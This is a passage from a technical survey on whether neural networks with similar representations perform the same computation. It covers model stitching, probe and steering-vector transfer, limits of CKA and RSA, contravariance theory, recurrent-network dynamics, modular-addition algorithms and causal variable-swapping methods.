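1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations are nearly the same as for the image.
2. Give the generated images to the unmodified receiver and record its outputs or activations.
3. Train the map to reproduce these responses from the sender's activations.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and compare its predictions with the receiver's.

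A receiver that relies on something the sender ignores will usually respond differently to a generated image than to the original. The map then learns the wrong correspondence and fails on ordinary images. With this method, the pixel network's agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance as the stitch moved to deeper layers. Agreement fell less for the other senders.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true functional similarity to check their method against. Low scores may also partly reflect how networks respond to generated images unlike any they were trained on. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did. This fits the concern, because ordinary networks tend to ignore different things in unnatural images. The method therefore exposes differences well, but it is less clear how much those differences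 matter on ordinary inputs.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A learned map between two language models also allows a practical test, which is to transfer a probe from one model to the other. Suppose both models process the same text, and a linear map M fitted to their centered activations X and Y gives Y ≈ XM. A probe with weights v on the second model computes Yv, which is approximately XMv. The same probe on the first model therefore has weights Mv and doesn't need to be trained on that model's activations.

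A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding s to the first model's activations corresponds to adding sM to the second's. So M converts steering vectors from the first model to the second, and probes from the second to the first. In the example, M halves the first coordinate to get from X to E. Adding (4, 0) moves input 3 to the position of input 1 in X, and M converts this vector to (2, 0), which does the same in E.

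Transferring a probe is stricter than stitching with a map trained on labels, because M is fitted without the probe's labels and so can't rearrange clusters to match them. But the colour and pixel experiments still apply. If formal language and legal topics always occur together in the text used to fit M, a probe for one may respond to the other after the transfer. A fair test needs text in which the two vary separately. It should also compare the transferred probe with one trained directly on the first model and one transferred through a map fitted to mismatched texts.

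Jha and colleagues' success in translating text embeddings is encouraging, but their maps were nonlinear and each embedding summarised a whole passage. So the result doesn't establish that a linear probe or steering vector would transfer between the hidden layers of two language models.

If a transferred probe works, the information can be read out along a corresponding direction in the second model, even if that model never uses it. If a transferred steering vector changes behaviour as intended, and random vectors of the same length do not, the second model's later layers respond to that direction. Showing that both models reach their answers by the same steps would require a causal comparison of their internal variables.

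## Whether similar representations mean the same computation

Two networks perform the same computation if they turn inputs into outputs by the same causal steps. Researchers treat a high similarity score as evidence that two networks perform the same computation, and a low score as evidence that they don't.

A CKA score alone doesn't show whether two networks perform the same computation. Two networks that share the hidden layer X have a CKA of 1, but they give different outputs for inputs 2 and 3 if one outputs the stronger distinction and the other the weaker one. X and E have a CKA of only 0.857, even though they can be hidden layers of ReLU networks with identical outputs. Inferring computation from CKA could still be reliable in practice if training rarely produces such cases.

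### Linear networks where function and representation come apart

Braun and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer, no activation function and squared error as its loss. Let H contain the hidden activations for the training inputs, W₁ the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with W₁Q and W₂ with Q⁻¹W₂ leaves the network's function unchanged. But if Q is not orthogonal, the replacement can change the similarity matrix from HHᵀ to HQQᵀHᵀ.

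How much freedom this leaves depends on what the weights minimise in addition to the training error:

| Type of solution | Also minimises | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₁W₂‖² | almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

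Braun and colleagues illustrated the freedom in the first two rows with a task in which a network links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that kept the outputs correct but made the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. With either minimum-norm solution, the similarity matrix reflected the hierarchy. But the two solutions generally have different matrices, so comparing one with the other can give a score below 1 even though both compute the same function.

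Braun and colleagues then varied the weights randomly among solutions of the same type and compared the hidden layers along the way. RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks had the same function. Regression scores were only slightly higher on average for networks with the same function. These scores depended mainly on the type of solution, because least-squares solutions can also carry input information the task doesn't need, which helps them predict other layers.

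### Which solutions noise favours

The weights of real networks aren't a random sample of all the solutions, so Braun and colleagues asked what might favour the minimum-norm ones. Good performance on new data doesn't favour them, because the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include some with almost arbitrary similarity matrices.

Robustness to input noise does not favour them either. Input noise reaches the outputs through the product W₁W₂, in which Q cancels, so requiring robustness to it selects least-squares solutions but does not constrain the hidden layer.

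Noise in the weights has a different effect. Random errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and random errors in W₁ do more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², plus a constant. Shrinking the activations requires larger outgoing weights, so there is a best compromise. Suppose the four-input network has to output exactly the numbers in X:

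| Hidden activations | ‖H‖² | ‖W₂‖² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| X with its columns divided by 2 and √2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The smallest sum any solution can have is 12, and only the last solution and its rotated copies reach it. They all have the same similarity matrix, which has a CKA of 0.98 with X and 0.95 with E.

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise, or training methods that favour small weights, could explain why separate networks and brains often develop similar representations. On this account, networks that solve the same task under either pressure would agree under CKA because the pressure favours some solutions over others, and computing the same function would not be enough to make them agree.

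### The same freedom in ReLU networks

The mathematics covers only linear networks, so Braun and colleagues also ran experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons from small random weights, and its similarity matrix grouped the images by digit. They then changed its activations for 1,024 training images until the activation matrix looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the output probabilities and the predictions for new images could have changed.

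For exact comparisons, they changed networks from eight random starts in four ways: rescaling neurons, duplicating neurons, adding neurons with zero outgoing weights, and altering incoming weights along directions in which the training images never vary. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered incoming weights. Weight noise harmed the networks with the other three changes, though duplication reduced the damage because the copies average out some of the noise.

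These results agree with the linear theory, but they don't show that ordinary training reaches the flexible solutions. The researchers had to construct the elephant representations, whereas training from small weights produced a representation organised by digit. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how a network reaches a solution, and that gradient descent may be implicitly biased towards solutions with small norms. Their result gives more reason for caution when the networks being compared were trained by different methods, because those methods may favour different solutions.

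### Why hard tasks might force agreement

*Contravariance Theory* makes the most ambitious argument for inferring shared computation from similar representations. Its name refers to Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The paper distinguishes weak and strong alignment between layers. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, individual neurons match except for their order and scale.

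Its first theorem says that weak alignment in two adjacent layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, for neurons that the task uses. For ReLU networks, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. The output of a ReLU neuron with input z₁ has a bend where z₁ = 0.
2. If the task's inputs cross this boundary and the neuron has nonzero outgoing weights, the bend also appears in the next layer.
3. Suppose the other network has the same information in rotated coordinates and applies a ReLU to z₁ + z₂. Its bend lies where z₁ + z₂ = 0.
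4. A linear map can't move or remove a bend. If the next layers are linearly related, the bends must be in the same places, so the two networks must have matching neurons.

The theorem also guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons match, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this architecture can solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 300, at least 30% of the layer's neurons must match.

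According to a second theorem, if two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, then every earlier layer is strongly aligned as well, except for a set of weight settings with probability zero. The paper calls this zippering. A minimal layer has no neurons whose functions duplicate or cancel one another. This condition excludes most obvious counterexamples, such as extra layers that transform the activations and then undo the transformation.

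If this holds for real networks, similar representations would be very good evidence of shared computation, because the networks would apply matching nonlinear steps in the same order. The paper cites image classifiers that Thobani and colleagues trained from different random initializations. The networks' representations matched well under a linear map just before each activation function, less well just after it, and well again before the next one.

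The guarantees rest on two assumptions that *Contravariance Theory* leaves for future work to test: that the networks are minimal, and that training doesn't steer their weights towards the exceptional cases. Two findings give reason to doubt the first. Raghu and colleagues kept only 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer, and the network stayed nearly as accurate. Nguyen and colleagues removed some layers of large image networks with little loss of accuracy. *Contravariance Theory* argues in response that a network can have more weights than necessary without most neurons in a layer being unused, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. The paper acknowledges that measuring m would take experiments such as pruning a layer or retraining the network with fewer neurons.

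Real networks are also only approximately aligned, and a mismatch in the last layer can correspond to a larger mismatch in earlier layers. The approximate version of the zippering theorem multiplies the squared error by a constant for each layer. If the error could double at each of ten layers, the squared error could grow by a factor of about a million. The paper does not calculate these constants for any real architecture, so it is unclear how much agreement the theorem guarantees in practice.

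A complete match between neurons does not guarantee a high CKA or RSA score, because duplicated neurons change both scores. But a CKA score close to 1 does imply a good match under rotation and scaling, and therefore weak alignment. The theory supports conclusions from very high CKA scores more than conclusions from low ones.

The theory also predicts that, among networks that do well on a hard task, linear regression will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but they included untrained networks, to which the theory doesn't apply. In transformers, the theory predicts that attention heads and feed-forward neurons will match across networks, but that residual streams will match only up to a linear transformation.

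### What equal outputs imply

The zippering argument starts from agreement at the last layer. Work on identifiability asks when the outputs alone guarantee such agreement. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)) for input x. Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector, with M entries, and g(y) is a vector for the label. Most classifiers and language models have this form. For two models with exactly the same output probabilities, earlier work had established a linear relation:

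1. Choose a reference label y₀. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The other model, with f′ and g′, gives the same ratios. The two dot products are therefore equal for every input and label.
3. Take M labels whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for the other model to get L′. With activations written as rows, f(x)L = f′(x)L′.
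4. L is invertible, so f(x) = f′(x)L′L⁻¹. One hidden layer is a linear map of the other.

The argument applies only when there are more labels than hidden dimensions. Language models usually meet this condition because their labels are the tens of thousands of tokens in their vocabulary, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer does not.

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations. Here "nearly equal" means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof uses two models whose activations form a cluster for each label, with the clusters arranged in a different order in each model. Lengthening the label vectors then makes both models more confident without changing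 their hidden activations.

| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost identical while the hidden layers remain almost uncorrelated. If both models are nearly certain that a picture shows a cat, whether the second most likely class is dog or truck barely affects the KL divergence. But the ratios between the tiny probabilities of the unlikely classes determine where the cat cluster lies relative to the others. Language models may have the same problem, since often only a few next tokens are plausible.

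Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional last hidden layers. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55, so similar performance does not ensure similar representations. The pair is not a real-world example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which means their outputs were not close.

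They also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on differences in log-probabilities, so that disagreements about very unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the last layers, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below about 0.0007 for 768. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply.

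In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had outputs that were closer under this distance and representations that were more similar. This agrees with the idea that training narrows the possible representations further than the outputs alone do. The proofs cover only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry and the same fixed points

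A recurrent network updates a hidden state at each step of its input sequence, so researchers can study how the state moves as well as where it is. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds.

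One task was to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The networks typically stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point. A network stays in such a state when no new signal arrives, and returns to it after a small disturbance. Unstable fixed points between these states directed the network from one memory to another when a signal changed.

SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then reduced each network to a graph whose nodes were its fixed points and whose edges gave the probability of moving from one to another after a small push. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. A low similarity score therefore did not mean that the networks stored and changed their memories in different ways.

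They found the same contrast when networks had to produce sine waves of a requested frequency. Each frequency had a single fixed point, around which the state circled at nearly the right speed. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. In every architecture, the state moved along an approximate line of fixed points that represented the running total. But the arrangement of these points varied with the activation function. Architectures with gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps, also spread the total over more dimensions than simple recurrent networks did.

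High scores could also be misleading. On the third task, the mean canonical correlation was sometimes higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions.

The fixed-point method is also biased towards agreement, because it can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points. In the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total. Those networks may have solved the task differently.

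In 2023, Ostrow and colleagues proposed dynamical similarity analysis as a way to compare dynamics without finding fixed points:

1. For each network, join the activations from several successive time steps into one longer vector.
2. Fit a matrix A that predicts each of these vectors from the one before it.
3. Measure how far apart the two networks' matrices are after the best orthogonal change of coordinates, by finding the orthogonal matrix C that minimises ‖A_X − C A_Y Cᵀ‖.

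In tests, the method distinguished recurrent networks with equivalent dynamics from those without, which geometric measures failed to do. But it relies on observed activations, so it covers only the states in the recordings. If those states never leave their usual path, the fitted matrix is little help in predicting how the network would respond to a disturbance.

### Different features and different algorithms

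Two networks that respond to different features can also have similar geometry if those features vary together in the test inputs, as with the coloured digits in the stitching experiments. In 2022, Dujmović and colleagues showed that this can give image-processing networks high RSA scores, and called it a mimic effect.

Networks trained on modular addition can use different algorithms even when they represent the input numbers in the same way. Modular addition works like a clock, where 7 + 8 gives 3 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that small networks learn for this task. Both place the numbers around circles, so that the two numbers being added, a and b, have angles α and β.

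- **Clock.** The network multiplies coordinates to obtain the angle of the sum, for example with cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
- **Pizza.** The network adds the two points as vectors. The result lies along the line at angle (α + β)/2, and its length is 2|cos((α − β)/2)|. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the length is zero and that circle gives no answer, so the network needs several circles.

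Comparing the first layers would not detect the difference if the circles were the same. The first layers can also look dissimilar even if both networks go on to use the same algorithm. One network may place neighbouring numbers one step apart on its circle, while another places them two steps apart. The coordinates of the two circles are then uncorrelated over all the numbers on the dial, which makes their linear CKA 0.

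Researchers disagree about how many different algorithms these networks learn. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the apparently different solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. They did not deny that the networks differ in detail, so the dispute is partly about which details matter when counting algorithms.

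### Swapping variables between networks

A more direct test is to intervene on a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tests in this way whether a single network implements a proposed algorithm. Its method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of activation space after which a few coordinates should contain one variable of the algorithm, such as a running count. If they do, replacing those coordinates with their values from another input should change the output as if only that variable had changed.

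Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to pairs of networks:

1. Learn one orthogonal matrix for each network, together with an overall scale factor. The first k rotated coordinates should contain the shared variable.
2. Run the source network on one input and the target network on another, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Replace the target's first k coordinates with the source's, rotate the vector back, and let the target network continue from there.
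4. Count how often the target gives the output it should give if the variable had the source's value.
5. Test both directions between the networks as well as swaps within each network, and report the lowest success rate.

Grant tried this on a counting task. A network sees between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens. The swaps worked well between gated recurrent networks trained from different random starts, even at the input layer, where RSA with rank correlation gave a low score. When the same dissimilarity tables were compared with an ordinary correlation, the score was close to its maximum, so much of the apparent difference came from the ranking.

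The result was the reverse between a recurrent network and a transformer, where CKA and RSA were high for the hidden states but swaps rarely worked. Earlier work found that the recurrent network carries a count in its hidden state, while the transformer recalculates the count at each step from the previous tokens, so changing the transformer's current state doesn't change the count it uses next. The similar representations therefore have different causal roles. The networks may still have something in common, because the test covered only one location in each and the transformer's count depends on activations elsewhere.

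The swaps were also a stricter test than stitching. A map of rank 2 was enough to stitch two recurrent networks together almost perfectly, whereas successful swaps needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the whole state, so the map only has to produce one workable state for each required behaviour. The map can also use source activity that the source network does not use. A swap leaves the rest of the target's state in place, so the inserted variable has to be compatible with it.

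Grant also compared recurrent networks trained to repeat a count, round it to the nearest multiple of three, or give its remainder after division by four. Within each network, one numeric variable explained the behaviour. All the networks represented number, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so their representations were not interchangeable.

In a test on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, swaps between models fine-tuned to be toxic worked better than swaps between toxic and non-toxic models. But non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones, so the test is only weak evidence that the method could detect an undesirable model.

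Grant notes that the method can't guarantee that the swapped coordinates contain only the relevant variable. It is also harder to use in brain comparisons, because researchers can often record brain activity but not change it. Grant's workaround trains the swapped activations to resemble recorded ones that already have the desired value. This worked when one of two artificial networks stood in for the brain, but checking it required intervening on that network. The same check in a real brain would require a way to stimulate it.

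### Comparing mechanisms without naming the algorithm

Someone has to propose a variable before it can be swapped. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models share a mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

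To compute the congruity score of two models, researchers first alter components that earlier tests found irrelevant to a model's behaviour on the task. This produces variants with the same mechanism but different activations. They then use a distance based on linear maps in both directions to check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model. If the two models share a mechanism, the variant and the second model should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants.

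Sun and Toneva tested congruity on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Each algorithm had 100 transformer variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, and it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity therefore reflected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

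They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models within each family solve this task the same way, but the two families differ. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the pairs with one model from each family scored unexpectedly high. If such results hold up, researchers could study a mechanism in a small model and apply the findings to a larger one.

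The language-model test is less conclusive than the hand-written one because the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations differ even if the mechanism were the same. Researchers using the method don't have to name the algorithm, but they still have to locate it, because they need to know which components are irrelevant. The method's advantage over a single CKA score is that it compares the difference between two models with a baseline of differences known not to affect the mechanism.

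### Where the disagreement lies

Braun and colleagues and *Contravariance Theory* seem to reach opposite conclusions, but their theorems are compatible. Both find that restricted solutions have largely fixed representations and that unrestricted ones can vary. They disagree about how close trained networks come to the restricted case. Experiments could narrow this gap by measuring how many neurons a layer can lose before performance drops, and by checking whether networks with less redundancy agree more. *Contravariance Theory* cites one supporting result from Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar dynamics, even though their weights became more different. (Almudévar and Ortega's proof that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity does not bear on this dispute, since it concerns what a decoder could extract,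 not what the later layers do.)

More experiments would not settle what should count as the same computation, because that depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm we choose. Sun and Toneva point out that if the description includes every detail of a network, only that network implements the algorithm, while if it specifies only inputs and outputs, every network with the same function does. They prove that large differences between representations imply different mechanisms, provided that the outputs are close and that small changes in a mechanism cause only small changes in its representation. Similar representations imply similar mechanisms only when the description is detailed enough to rule out most alternatives.

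This is why the same two networks can reasonably count as both alike and different. Simple and gated recurrent networks both keep a running total along a line of fixed points, but they use different numbers of dimensions. A finding that one keeps a running total could therefore apply to the other, but a finding about the single direction that stores the total might not. Similarly, the clock and pizza networks may share an abstract algorithm but differ in how they combine two numbers.
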